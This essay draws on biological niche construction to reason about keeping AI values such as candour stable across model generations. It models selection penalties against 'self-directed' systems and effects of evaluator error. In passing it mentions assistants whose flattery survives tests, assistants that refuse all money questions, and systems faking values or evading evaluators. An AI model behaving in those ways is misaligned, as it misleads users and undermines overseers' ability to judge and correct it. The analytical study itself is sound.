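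Beavers can transform a landscape when there are enough of them. On the Kabetogama Peninsula in northern Minnesota, the number of dams grew from 71 in 1940 to 835 in 1986 as the population recovered from trapping. A dam and its lake can last for decades, according to *Evolutionary significance of niche construction*.

Beavers also undermine their own niche by eating the trees around it. In one area of southern Finland, they stayed at a flooded site for about three years on average and returned about nine years after leaving, once the trees had grown back. While they are away, nobody repairs the dam, so it eventually breaks, the pond drains, and grasses and sedges colonise the mud.

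When beavers stop maintaining a dam, the drained pond can remain a meadow for decades instead of returning to forest. Flooding kills the soil fungi that spruce roots depend on, and the voles that could bring back the spores tend to avoid open meadow. A company that abandoned a system of AI monitoring might likewise not get back the conditions it had before, since its models and staff would have adapted to the monitoring.

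### Leafcutter ants and their gardens

Leafcutter ants probably could not leave their niche untended for even a few weeks. They carry pieces of leaf underground, chew them to a pulp and grow a fungus on it to feed the colony. A mature colony may have several million workers, nearly all of them daughters of one queen, so the garden benefits the workers' close relatives. One Brazilian nest that entomologists excavated had 1,920 chambers, 238 of which held fungus gardens and ants. The ants had brought about 40 tonnes of soil to the surface.

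The warm, damp gardens where leafcutter ants grow fungus on chopped leaves also suit many moulds. Workers lick spores off the fungus ("grooming") and pull out infected pieces ("weeding"). They also carry spent material to dumps outside the nest or in separate chambers. Waste can infect the garden, so in at least one species the waste workers rarely go near the garden, and other ants attack them if they try to return.

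The most troublesome weed is *Escovopsis*, a specialised fungal parasite of ant gardens. In a 2001 experiment, Currie and Stuart infected gardens with either *Escovopsis* or *Trichoderma*, a common mould that attacks many fungi. The ants responded to both by grooming and weeding, which they seldom did in healthy gardens. They soon got rid of the *Trichoderma*, but they failed to eliminate the *Escovopsis* even though they worked harder and longer against it.

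Bacteria on the bodies of some leafcutters also produce antibiotics against the parasite, while other leafcutters rely more on secretions from their own glands. Biologists disagree about how dangerous *Escovopsis* is to a healthy colony, since many colonies live with it for years. But ants have farmed fungi for more than 50 million years, and weeding still can't rid their gardens of this specialist pest.

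The two infections suggest that upkeep gets harder when the threat has evolved to beat it. *Escovopsis* depends on getting past the ants, while ordinary moulds don't. In AI, an accidental bias in the ratings would be more like an ordinary mould, while flattery that had survived many rounds of tests for it would be more like *Escovopsis*, because those tests would have missed whatever remained.

### Is this really a theory?

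In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), published before the term "niche construction" existed, Richard Dawkins treated a beaver's dam as an effect of the beaver's genes that lies outside its body. Genes for better dams spread because beavers with better dams leave more young, just as genes for better teeth do. In 2004 he wrote that niche construction was a phrase "that should be abandoned forthwith". He objected that it lumps together structures that evolved because they help their builders and mere side effects, such as the carbon dioxide animals breathe out.

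The sceptics among Scott-Phillips and colleagues recognise only four evolutionary processes: natural selection, mutation, migration and random drift. They liken niche construction to a change in the climate, and doubt that it systematically improves the fit between organisms and their surroundings. For instance, parasites that compete inside a host may use it up so fast that they kill it. Manning and Godfray (2004), in *Niche Markets*, had already called the 2003 book "a work of advocacy".

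Laland, the only advocate among the five, replies that niche construction differs from other environmental change. The amount of dammed water depends on how many beavers there are, sometimes over many generations, while the weather does not, and this dependence causes the delays and momentum. He adds that organisms act on information about what they need, so their changes usually help them, at least in the short term. In his best historical example, biologists using the standard approach long assumed that genes for digesting milk in adulthood spread before dairy farming, but research by people sympathetic to his view helped to show that the farming came first. The sceptics answer that standard theory explains the corrected order equally well, and Laland concedes that standard theory could in principle have made any of his theory's predictions.

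*Organism-Constructed Environments are Different* (2019) announced a study in which Laland and four colleagues compared selection from sources that organisms build or regulate with selection from other sources. Using more than a thousand published field measurements, they found that selection from constructed sources was weaker and varied less from year to year. A designer of stable environments would hope for this result. But the measurements came from many species and traits, which may have differed in other ways, and Laland says the wider idea "remains contentious".

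The two-gene models are ordinary population genetics, so a sceptic can accept the delays and thresholds without accepting niche construction as a separate process. For developers, the most important part of the dispute is the sceptics' doubt about systematic improvement. Dams suit beavers because beavers that built bad ones left fewer young. A company's tests don't undergo that kind of selection, and a bad test can stay in use for years if the models that pass it sell well. So someone has to keep checking that the tests still favour the value they were written to protect.

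## When have constructed niches failed or created new pressures?

Constructed niches can fail for different reasons, and what prevents one failure may not prevent another. Six cases from microbiology, fisheries, farming and human history each illustrate a different reason. In one laboratory experiment, a dose of antibiotic saved a population of bacteria, and on cotton farms, leaving some plants for a pest to eat is a good way to control it. A developer who noticed that an assistant was becoming less candid would need to know why before choosing a remedy. The comparisons with AI are analogies, because none of the researchers was studying AI.

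### Self-destruction

Some soil bacteria of the genus *Paenibacillus* turn sugar into organic acids and release them into their surroundings. In *Ecological suicide in microbes*, Ratzke, Denk and Gore (2018) grew these bacteria in a neutral liquid containing 1% glucose. As the bacteria multiplied, the pH fell from 7 to about 4, a thousandfold increase in acidity. *Paenibacillus* can't survive at that pH, so the population went straight from growing to dying. After 24 hours the researchers found no living cells.

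To check that the acid was responsible, the researchers added phosphate, a buffer that resists changes in pH. The bacteria all died with 10 millimoles per litre but survived with 100. At 26, cultures that started with many bacteria died, while those that started with few grew. When the researchers moved a hundredth of such a culture into fresh liquid every day, its population rose and fell, because a dense population left few survivors, and those few did little to acidify the liquid the next day.

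Anything that slowed growth could also save the population. Bacteria with the most food died out, while those given less sugar survived. Moderate amounts of alcohol, salt or the antibiotic kanamycin also saved the population, though all three kill these bacteria at higher doses.

More than one species of bacteria can kill itself off by changing the pH of its surroundings. Ratzke and colleagues screened 119 strains of soil bacteria and tested the ones that changed the pH most. About a quarter of those died out with little buffer but survived with more. Another species, *Pseudomonas veronii*, makes its surroundings more alkaline even though it prefers them acidic, according to *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*. In experiments of this kind, buffer often saved the population by delaying the pH change, with little effect on the final pH.

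Ratzke and colleagues suspect that this self-destruction persists because a bacterium that uses up sugar quickly does better than a slower neighbour, even though the whole population then dies. Some species of *Burkholderia* avoid the problem by sensing how crowded they are and changing their metabolism in time. Mutants that have lost this ability die out much as *Paenibacillus* does.

The AI analogy would be an assistant whose flattery leads users and raters to expect praise, so that the ratings available for training its successors get worse as it becomes more popular. Unlike the acid, which kills the bacteria, bad ratings need not hurt the assistant's sales, so this decline has no obvious end. However, developers can store old ratings and go back to them, an option the bacteria lack because they have only the liquid they are in.

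### Free-riding

Yeast can live on table sugar, but it first has to split the sugar into glucose and fructose. It does this with an enzyme called invertase, which works just outside the cell membrane. About 99% of the glucose and fructose drifts away from the cell that made the enzyme to other cells. A cell that makes no invertase can therefore live on sugar its neighbours have split, without using resources to make the enzyme.

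In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) mixed ordinary yeast with a strain that lacked the gene for the enzyme invertase. Every day they diluted the cultures 667-fold into fresh medium. In cultures that started with enough producers, the non-producers spread until only about 9% of the cells made invertase.

The non-producers never took over completely. When producers became scarce, so did glucose, and the population shrank. In a sparse population, little shared glucose is available, and the 1% that producers keep of the glucose they make is enough to give them an advantage. The producers' share then rose, the population recovered, and the non-producers started to gain again. Plotted against each other, population size and the share of producers spiralled towards a steady state.

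In that steady state, the population was almost as large as one of only producers, so anyone measuring only its size would have concluded that free-riding did no harm. Sanchez and Gore then made conditions worse, using six cultures of each kind in each test.

| | Producers only | Mixed with non-producers |
|---|---|---|
| Cells per microlitre in the steady state | 59,600 | 57,800 |
| Share of cells that make the enzyme | 100% | 8.6% |
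| Survived one day of 32,000-fold dilution | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Survived a sudden, lasting rise to 1,739-fold dilution | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Survived the same rise in two steps, ten days apart | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

A population needs a minimum density of producers to make enough glucose for growth. After the same dilution, a mixed culture had about a twelfth as many producers as a pure one, so it was much closer to that minimum. Mixed cultures could withstand shocks only about a fifth as strong as those pure cultures could withstand. When conditions worsened in steps, the producers had time to regain some of their share between steps.

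The percentage of producers was a poor indicator of danger, because it rose in cultures that had fallen below the minimum while their populations died out.

One remedy is to let producers keep more of what they make. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* reports that this helps cooperation spread in a microbial population. The beavers are a similar case, since their ponds mostly benefit the family that built the dam. Gradual changes also helped in these experiments, but only when the researchers controlled how fast conditions worsened.

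It is unclear how much of this happens outside the laboratory. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 wild strains and found that all of them made invertase. Sanchez and Gore's non-producers came from a laboratory strain with the invertase gene deleted, so their experiment shows what free-riders can do to a population but doesn't show that wild yeast suffers from them.

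By analogy, AI companies that pay for shared safety tests would be the producers, and companies that benefit from the resulting public trust without contributing would be the non-producers. Unlike yeast, companies can find out who isn't contributing, and they or a government can respond. But the size of the yeast population suggests that the industry's success may be a poor measure of how well such an arrangement is working, because the industry might do equally well with very few contributors until something went badly wrong.

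### Cost without reward

The yeast producers got at least 1% of the sugar they released, but engineered bacteria often get nothing from what they make. Rugbjerg, Myling-Petersen and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse genetic error modes constrain large-scale bio-based production*, studied *E. coli* engineered to make mevalonic acid, a raw material for medicines, flavours and fuels. One intermediate chemical is toxic to the cell, and cells with the production genes grew about 30% more slowly than cells without them.

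Filling a 200-cubic-metre industrial tank from a frozen sample takes 60 to 80 generations of bacteria. One experiment imitated this by moving five cultures into fresh medium every eight hours. Production started to decline at generation 34 and was undetectable by about generation 70, while the cultures grew faster and faster.

Mobile elements, stretches of DNA that can insert themselves elsewhere in a cell's DNA, had landed in the production genes and broken them. The production genes sit on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that also carries a gene for antibiotic resistance. To keep cells from losing these genes, the researchers had added the antibiotic to the medium, which killed any cell that lost the plasmid. The cells kept the plasmid, but a cell with broken production genes still had its resistance gene and grew faster than its neighbours.

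Rugbjerg and colleagues described the decline with a model of two groups of cells. In a simple form, with P for the number of producers and N for non-producers, it is:

dP/dt = (1 − L)rP − kP

dN/dt = rN + kP

Here r is the growth rate of a non-producer, L is the fraction by which production reduces that rate, and k is the rate at which mutations turn producers into non-producers. Once non-producers have appeared, the ratio of non-producers to producers (N/P) grows at a rate of roughly Lr. If L is 30%, the ratio doubles in a little over two producer generations.

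That makes the problem hard to see early on. If mutations affect one producer in ten million per generation, non-producers are still less than 3% of the population after 37 generations, about enough to grow a laboratory culture. After 60 generations, enough for a tank of two cubic metres, they make up 96%. A company could test its bacteria in the laboratory, find that almost all of them still produce, and then lose nearly all its production in the factory.

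In the model, a lower mutation rate mainly delays the decline, while a lower production burden mainly makes it less steep. The researchers tried three changes, and each kept production going for longer.

| Change | Effect on production | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Saltier medium, which reduced the growth advantage of non-producers | Time until half was gone rose from 54 to 66 generations | Cells made less product to begin with |
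| A strain of *E. coli* without these mobile elements | Mostly intact after 89 generations | Cells made less product to begin with |
| A gene the cell needs to live, placed directly after the production genes | Time until half was gone rose from 53 to 63 generations | Slower growth, and other kinds of mutation became more common |

The vital gene was meant to tie production to growth. Many mobile elements switch off the genes that follow them, so one that broke the production genes would also silence the vital gene, which the cell couldn't live without. The researchers tried the vital gene at eight predicted strengths, and in several versions it seemed to be too active, which made production less stable. Even in the version that worked, small mutations could still break the production genes without silencing the vital gene.

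In *Synthetic addiction extends the productive life time of engineered Escherichia coli populations*, Rugbjerg, Sarup-Lytzen and colleagues (2018) tied cell growth to the product, mevalonic acid. A sensor inside the cell detected the acid and controlled two vital genes, so a cell that stopped making it could no longer grow properly. *Balancing Cell Growth and Product Synthesis for Efficient Microbial Cell Factories* reports that these cells kept production high for 95 generations, while production stopped completely in a strain without the sensor. *The future of self-selecting and stable fermentations* points out that designers don't have to predict how production might fail, because the method depends only on whether the product is present.

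An assistant would be in a similar position if candour drove users away and neither its sales nor its test scores depended on being candid. The remedy is harder to apply to an assistant, because a sensor can detect mevalonic acid but nothing detects candour so directly. In practice, the assistant's success would have to depend on somebody's judgement of its candour. A crude test might have the same weakness as the antibiotic, since an assistant could keep whatever the test measured and lose the rest of its candour.

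### Adaptation to the artificial setting

Salmon hatcheries raise young fish in captivity and release them into rivers, partly for fishermen to catch and partly to rebuild wild populations. Each year they release nearly 5.5 billion into rivers that drain into the Pacific. Hatcheries give the young fish plenty of food, but they also affect which ones go on to breed.

In a 2007 study, Hitoshi Araki and colleagues compared two groups of steelhead, a form of rainbow trout that migrates to the sea, from Oregon's Hood River. The groups had grown up together in the same hatchery, but fish in one had two wild parents, while fish in the other had one wild parent and one hatchery-raised parent. After the fish returned from the sea and spawned in the river, the researchers used genetic tests to match the next generation of adults to their parents. The fish with a hatchery-raised parent had only 55–60%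 as many offspring as the others, as Christie, Ford and Blouin (2014) recount in *On the reproductive success of early-generation hatchery fish in the wild*. Both groups had the same upbringing, so the difference was probably inherited.

The effect also appeared in fish that had never been in a hatchery. Among steelhead born in the river, those with two parents from the hatchery had 37% of the reproductive success of those with two wild parents.

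Steelhead that do well in the hatchery tend to do badly in the river. First-generation hatchery fish from the Hood River had about 15% lower lifetime reproductive success than wild fish when both spawned in the river, but nearly twice the success when both bred in captivity. Among wild fish taken into the hatchery to breed, those that did best there had offspring that did worst in the wild.

Christie, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Heritable Genetic Effects Caused by a Single Generation of Captive Breeding*, looked for a genetic basis in steelhead from another Oregon river, the Siletz. They bred hatchery fish with hatchery fish, wild with wild, and each with the other, then raised all the offspring under the same conditions. They found 385 genes that differed in activity between the two unmixed groups. Only five differed between offspring with a hatchery mother and a wild father and offspring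 with the reverse. If the mother's upbringing had caused the difference, the two mixed groups should have differed about as much as the unmixed ones.

The most likely pressure is selection for fast growth. Hatcheries feed steelhead a rich diet and release them after one year, while wild steelhead usually take two years to leave for the sea. Larger fish are more likely to survive the ocean, so a fish that grows quickly in its first year has a big advantage. Christie and colleagues can't rule out that some of the difference comes from inherited changes in how genes switch on and off, rather than in the genes themselves.

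The evidence from other rivers is less clear. The 2014 review combined 51 estimates from six studies and found that early-generation hatchery fish averaged half the reproductive success of wild fish. But in Washington's Wenatchee River and Oregon's Umpqua, fish with more hatchery ancestry did no worse than hatchery fish with less. Being raised in a hatchery may explain more of the problem there. In the Wenatchee, hatchery fish tended to spawn further downstream, where fish had fewer offspring.

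Some programmes seem to have done more good than harm. Berejikian and Van Doornik (2018), in *Increased natural reproduction and genetic diversity one generation after cessation*, followed steelhead for 17 years and found 2.6 times as many naturally made nests in the generation after a conservation programme, while numbers in four populations without a programme stayed level or fell.

*Supportive breeding boosts natural population abundance with minimal negative impacts on fitness* also reached a favourable conclusion about hatchery breeding, in this case of Chinook salmon. But its main comparison left out fish with no returning offspring. When Christie and colleagues included them, hatchery fish had about 63% of the reproductive success of wild fish. In some years, there were so few fish that the study could have missed any reduction smaller than 50%.

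Hatcheries can reduce the damage by breeding from wild fish each year and releasing the young sooner. In the Umpqua, coho salmon released before their first feed did slightly better than those kept longer, but the males released early still had only 62% of the reproductive success of wild males.

In AI, the analogous condition would be a training programme built on simulated conversations, which might favour models that handle those conversations well and real ones badly. Developers can add real conversations to training, an advantage over hatcheries, which can't recreate the ocean. But it would be very difficult to count how often an assistant failed to question a bad business plan, whereas researchers can count a steelhead's offspring.

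### Lapsed compliance

Bt cotton contains a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes the plant poisonous to certain insects. One of its main targets is the pink bollworm, a moth whose larvae bore into cotton bolls and eat the seeds. Because the toxin kills almost every ordinary larva, any larva that can survive it has an enormous advantage.

Farmers can delay resistance by planting refuges, areas of ordinary cotton where susceptible insects survive. This works best when resistance is recessive, meaning that a larva needs two copies of the resistance gene to survive. Suppose ten resistant moths emerge from a field of Bt cotton. If no others are nearby, they mate with one another, and all their offspring are resistant. If a refuge supplies 990 susceptible moths, the resistant moths will mate with susceptible ones about 99% of the time. The offspring of those matings inherit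 only one copy of the gene and die on Bt cotton.

A refuge therefore protects the crop by weakening selection on the pest. The farmer who plants it loses some cotton to larvae, but much of the benefit goes to neighbours and future seasons.

*A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries* reports that Bt cotton was the main means of controlling the pink bollworm in Arizona from 1996 to 2006. The Environmental Protection Agency required a refuge equal to at least 5% of the area of each Bt field, and many farmers planted one row of ordinary cotton for every six to ten rows of Bt cotton. Depending on the region, between 70% and 100% of fields complied.

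*Managing Practical Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bt Cotton in China* describes how growers and scientists then began releasing large numbers of sterile moths to try to eradicate the pest. Sterile moths can take the place of a refuge without feeding on the crop, because a resistant moth that mates with a sterile one leaves no offspring.

India had a stricter rule and a worse result. Its government required refuges on at least 20% of the total cotton area, but farmers largely failed to plant them. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* sets out what followed:

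| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Legal planting of Bt cotton with one toxin begins |
| 2006 | Cotton with two toxins becomes available |
| 2008 | Researchers collect resistant pink bollworms in Gujarat |
| 2010 | Resistance to the original toxin has appeared in two neighbouring states |
| 2015 | Researchers document widespread resistance to the two-toxin cotton |
| 2019 | Bt cotton still makes up 94% of the cotton planted |

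In some years, farmers in the Ballari district of southern India suffered very large losses to the pink bollworm, even though they grew Bt cotton, which was supposed to resist it. *Sustainable agriculture and GM crops* describes how short-run profits encouraged farmers to plant more Bt cotton and leave fewer natural refuges, with poor results in the long run.

Compliance may not be the whole explanation. Much of India's Bt cotton is hybrid, and *Segregation of Cry Genes in the Seeds Produced by F1 Bollgard® II* argues that this exposed pink bollworms to uneven doses of toxin. The seeds inside the bolls are the plant's next generation, and they don't all inherit the toxin genes. If a hybrid has a single copy of such a gene and fertilises itself, about a quarter of its seeds will have none. Larvae that move between toxic and harmless seeds may get a dose that some of them can survive. If so,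 refuges alone might not have been enough. Arizona and India differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to settle the question.

The warning in 2008 came seven years before researchers documented widespread failure of the two-toxin cotton. According to *Increased Frequency of Pink Bollworm Resistance to Bt Toxin Cry1Ac in China*, the main purpose of monitoring is to find resistance early enough to act before control fails. India had some of that time, but monitoring alone does not get refuges planted. Another approach is to mix ordinary seed with Bt seed, so that farmers who sow the mixture plant a refuge automatically. Chinese researchers discuss such mixtures as a tactic against the pink bollworm.

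The AI analogy is a rule about safety testing that each company gains by ignoring, because the harm would come later and fall mostly on other people. The analogy is weakest on enforcement, because India would have had to inspect an enormous number of small farms, whereas inspectors could visit all of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems.

### A new pressure that stays

West African yam farmers cleared land to grow food, and they succeeded. But malaria mosquitoes bred in the clearings, which put a new pressure on the farmers by strengthening selection for the sickle-cell gene.

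One copy of the gene is protective, but people with two copies have sickle-cell disease, which until modern medicine usually killed them in childhood. As an invented example, suppose malaria reduces the reproductive success of people without the gene by 11%, and people with two copies leave no children. Selection favours the gene while it is rare and opposes it once it is common, so it settles at a fixed level:

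0.11 / (0.11 + 1) ≈ 0.1

At that level, about a tenth of all copies of the gene are the sickle-cell version. Roughly 18% of children have one sickle-cell copy and gain some protection against malaria, and about 1% have two copies and the disease.

Removing malaria would not quickly reverse this. Most copies of the gene would be in people with only one copy, who would have no disadvantage, so selection could remove only the copies in people with two. In the same example, the gene would take ten generations, or about 250 years, to become half as common. Its frequency would take 90 generations to fall from 10% to 1%.

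The evidence for the West African case is less direct than for the other five, because nobody recorded it as it happened. The first step, in which clearing forest gives malaria mosquitoes more places to breed, is well established. Many of the mosquitoes that carry malaria breed in sunlit pools, and *Global warming and malaria* calls forest clearance "a classic cause of the emergence of malaria problems". *Land-use patterns and their implication on malaria transmission in Kilosa District, Tanzania* also connects farming and deforestation with more mosquito breeding sites.

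But more mosquitoes do not always mean more disease. *Inland valley rice production systems and malaria infection and disease* compared three farming systems in the forests of western Côte d'Ivoire. Growing rice in the valleys appeared to increase the risk of transmission, but rates of infection and illness were no higher. The comparison is less certain because more people were away during the medical surveys in the villages without valley rice. If the result is right, farming could change the mosquitoes in an area without strengthening selection on the people there.

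Farmers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing how they use the land. For example, cultivating hollows in the ground can leave some malaria mosquitoes with fewer places to breed. The first yam farmers would have had difficulty knowing this, since people only learned at the end of the nineteenth century that mosquitoes transmit malaria.

By analogy, a developer might heavily penalise harmful financial advice, which could favour assistants that refuse to discuss money at all, even with the woman planning her bakery. Developers can retrain a model far faster than selection can remove a human gene, so the habit need not last for centuries. But a company's customers, lawyers and staff may have got used to an assistant that refuses, and some would probably object to changing it back.

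## How strong must the environment's push be to hold a value?

The bacteria engineered to make mevalonic acid stopped making it because production slowed their growth and mutations kept breaking the production genes. An AI value could disappear in the same two ways. Systems with the value may leave fewer successors than systems without it, and retraining may remove it from some of the successors they do leave. A designed environment has to make up for both losses.

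Evolutionary theory offers ways to calculate how strong the environment's push must be to hold a value. Nobody has measured the relevant quantities for a real AI value, so the numbers can only illustrate how those quantities interact.

### Making two terms cancel

The Price equation, also used in Kenneth Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, has a separate term for each of the two losses. One is the effect of selection, and the other is the effect of transmission, or how successors differ from their predecessors. A value holds steady when the two terms cancel.

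Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear* that the equation follows from definitions alone, so it predicts nothing without further assumptions. Critics have compared it to saying that a football team will win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know this. A developer can likewise learn from the equation that there are two things to work on, but needs a model to find out how much work each requires.

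Lo and Zhao (2026), two finance researchers at MIT, give a simple model of how strong the push must be in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. An aligned system gives up a fraction c of its successors to serve people, while a self-directed system puts everything into its own spread. Any system that evaluators judge to be self-directed loses a fraction π of its successors as a penalty. If evaluators always judge correctly, aligned systems leave 1 − c successors for every 1 − π that self-directed ones leave, so selection favours alignment when π is greater than c. For example, if aligned systems give up 10% of their successors, the penalty must exceed 10%.

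This rule assumes that aligned systems have only aligned successors. Suppose instead that 2% of aligned lineages lose the value each generation and none regain it. Each generation then multiplies the number of aligned systems by 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882 and the number of self-directed ones by 1 − π. The value survives only if π exceeds 1 − 0.882 = 0.118.

A penalty just above that threshold keeps the value from dying out, but it doesn't keep it common. If u is the fraction of aligned lineages that lose the value each generation, the self-directed share of the population settles at:

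u(1 − c)/(π − c)

| Penalty (π) | Self-directed share in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 100% |
| 0.12 | 90% |
| 0.15 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 9% |
| 1 | 2% |

At a penalty of 0.3, selection raises the aligned share by about 1.9 percentage points each generation, and losses in retraining lower it by the same amount. The last row shows the best result any penalty can achieve, because even if evaluators remove every self-directed system they find, 2% of the next generation will still lose the value in retraining.

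Without a penalty, a mostly aligned population is unstable and drifts away from alignment. With a penalty of 0.3, a mixture that is 91% aligned is stable, so a population that falls to 80% climbs back. Under a weaker penalty, alignment can still decline, but slowly enough that the problem is easy to miss. At a penalty of 0.12, a population that starts 99% aligned takes 52 generations to fall below half. Lo and Zhao estimate that an AI generation, one cycle of training and deployment, lasts three months to a year, so this decline would take 13 to 52 years.

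Developers can also reduce the loss rate, u, at which values fail to be transmitted. The long-run share of self-directed systems is proportional to u, so at a penalty of 0.12, cutting u from 2% to 0.5% lowers that share from 90% to about 23%. If u stays at 2% but developers retrain 2% of self-directed lineages to be aligned each generation, the share at the same penalty falls to about 37%.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that cultural traditions may look designed more because of biases in how people pass them on than because of selection among them. AI development is probably more like culture than genetics here, since engineers choose much of what a new model takes from an old one. If so, a developer who wants a candid assistant may achieve more by checking candour after every round of retraining than by being stricter about which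 models to release.

### Mistaken judgements

Evaluators also make mistakes, which weakens the push because some self-directed systems escape the penalty and some aligned ones receive it. If evaluators misjudge one system in ten of each kind, the penalty must exceed 0.145 rather than 0.118, with the same cost and loss rate as before. If they misjudge three in ten, it must exceed 0.27. Once they misjudge more than about 47%, no penalty is large enough, even though their judgements are still slightly better than chance.

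Nuanced values need a stronger push partly because evaluators are likely to make more mistakes about them. Tactful candour, for example, is harder to judge than refusal. Raising the penalty to compensate also strengthens the incentive to fake the value or evade the evaluators.

### The survival of the flattest

Nuance might also make a value easier to lose. Biologists often picture fitness as a landscape, where each location is a combination of traits and its height is how fit that combination is. A small change in any trait reduces fitness sharply on a narrow peak but only slightly on a broad one. If offspring often differ from their parents, a population on a low, broad peak can outgrow one on a high, narrow peak, because more of its offspring are still fit. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest".

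Harris gives a formula for a peak shaped like a bell curve, when offspring differ from their parents by random amounts:

λ = f_max × [2/(2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

Here λ is the factor by which the population on the peak grows each generation once it has settled down, and f_max is the height of the peak. The number of dimensions, d, is the number of traits that can vary independently. ν is the square of the ratio between the size of a typical change and the width of the peak, so a typical change is about a third of the width when ν is 0.1 and a tenth when ν is 0.01.

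| Dimensions (d) | Narrow peak: height 1, ν = 0.1 | Broad peak: height 0.5, ν = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

With one trait, the narrow peak wins easily. With ten, the broad peak wins even though it is half as high, because offspring on the narrow peak can change in any of ten traits, and each change sharply lowers their fitness. To keep the population on the narrow peak when there are ten traits, an environment would have to make that peak 2.9 times as high as the broad one. With twenty traits, it would have to be 8.6 times as high. The narrow peak would also win with ten traits, by 0.45 to 0.39, if a typical change were half as large.

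According to *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024), only the height of a peak matters when there is no mutation, but with enough mutation, a population can die out even on a very high peak.

### A test with viruses

Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, tested the idea on two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus. They grew both for about 100 generations under the same conditions, then measured the fitness of 1,000 individual clones from each. Population A included the fittest viruses but also many very unfit ones, while most viruses in population B were close to average. Harmful mutations did about seven times as much damage in A as in B.

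When the researchers mixed equal amounts of the two populations, A won. They then repeated the contest with increasing doses of a chemical that causes mutations. B did steadily better, and it won at doses above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second chemical that causes mutations also helped B. The researchers checked whether B was better at keeping the first chemical out of its genes, but B still carried more mutations than A after treatment.

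Other experiments had similar results. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes one with viroids, tiny strands of RNA that infect plants. The faster-growing type won under normal conditions, but the more robust type won when the researchers exposed the plants to ultraviolet light. In *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, less fit self-copying computer programs beat fitter ones once the mutation rate was high enough.

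In a model from *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes*, a gradual rise in the mutation rate makes the population jump suddenly from the high, narrow peak to the broad one. But *Robustness and epistasis in mutation-selection models* (2009) finds that when the genetic sequence is long enough, the population leaves the high peak and scatters without settling on the broad one.

### Is candour a narrow peak?

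Harris doesn't apply this result to human-like values, so extending it from viruses to candour is an inference. To be tactfully candid about the bakery, an assistant has to get the arithmetic, the timing and the tone right, and notice whether the user has already signed the lease. A small change in training could make it blunt or evasive. An assistant that praises every plan has much less to get right, and would probably still praise every plan after a small change. On this view, candour is a narrower peak than flattery, so it needs a bigger advantage to survive the same amount of retraining.

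There are good reasons to doubt the inference. The formula assumes that changes are random and equally likely in either direction, which Harris himself says is wrong for AI systems that design their own successors. The assumption doesn't fit ordinary training well either, because each update pushes the model towards a higher score. Candour may also have fewer dimensions than it seems. A language model that has learned from its training text what an honest friend is like might get the arithmetic, timing and tone right together, or lose them together.

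Developers may also be able to widen the peak by giving partial credit. If raters give no credit to an answer that mentions the rent clumsily, a slightly clumsy assistant scores as badly as a flatterer. Partial credit would penalise small failures less and help training bring the assistant back to full candour, but too much would let flattery score well too. I think the doubts about the formula are too serious for anyone to use it to set a penalty, but it does identify a risk that a test of today's model would miss. Two assistants could be equally candid now and differ greatly in how much retraining their candour would survive.

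### Rewarding alignment

Environments can also hold a value by rewarding it. Lo and Zhao's full model is mainly about rewards and help from people. Its basic unit is an AI instance, the fixed amount of computing power needed to run one copy of a standard model. Instances in the same lineage share a tendency to behave in the aligned way some fraction of the time, and Lo and Zhao track which tendencies spread.

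In most generations, a self-directed instance has m successors and an aligned one has m(1 − c), because the aligned one spends part of its resources on a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure. But with probability p, a failure hits every instance in a generation at once, such as a fault in their shared weights or an energy shortage. An instance's number of successors then depends on how well the lineage can recover by itself (h_A) and how much people help it (h_H).

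People try to direct their support to aligned instances. The targeting accuracy, s, is the probability that an aligned instance gets support, and a self-directed one gets it with probability 1 − s. In normal generations the support is a reward, B, measured as a fraction of m. The average numbers of successors are:

| | Normal generation | Generation with a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | m(1 − c + sB) | s × h_H + h_A |
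| Self-directed | m(1 + (1 − s)B) | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives the main condition. Aligned instances do at least as well in normal generations when:

(2s − 1)B ≥ c

If s is above one half, they also do better after a failure, so selection favours full alignment. With c = 0.1, the reward must be at least 0.1 if people always identify aligned systems correctly, 0.2 if they are right 75% of the time, and 0.5 if they are right 60% of the time. If people choose at random, no reward is large enough, because self-directed systems receive it just as often.

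The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, which biologists use to explain help between relatives, with 2s − 1 in place of relatedness. The model also allows free riding. If aligned systems make people richer and people then buy more AI of every kind, self-directed lineages gain as much as aligned ones, and selection still removes alignment. A company that makes a candid assistant therefore needs some benefit that rivals with flattering assistants don't get.

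### Alignment as insurance

Alignment can survive in this model even when rewards don't offset its growth disadvantage. Suppose there are no rewards, the disadvantage is 0.1, and a shared failure happens once in 50 generations on average (p = 0.02). Lineages can't recover on their own, and after a failure people restore every aligned instance and no others. A fully self-directed lineage grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. A lineage that keeps some aligned instances grows a little more slowly but can rebuild from the instances people restore.

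The next table compares lineage sizes after 49 normal generations and one failure. A size of 1 is what a fully self-directed lineage would have reached without the failure.

| Aligned share of the lineage | Relative size |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 5% | 0.039 |
| 20% | 0.074 |
| 50% | 0.041 |
| 100% | 0.006 |

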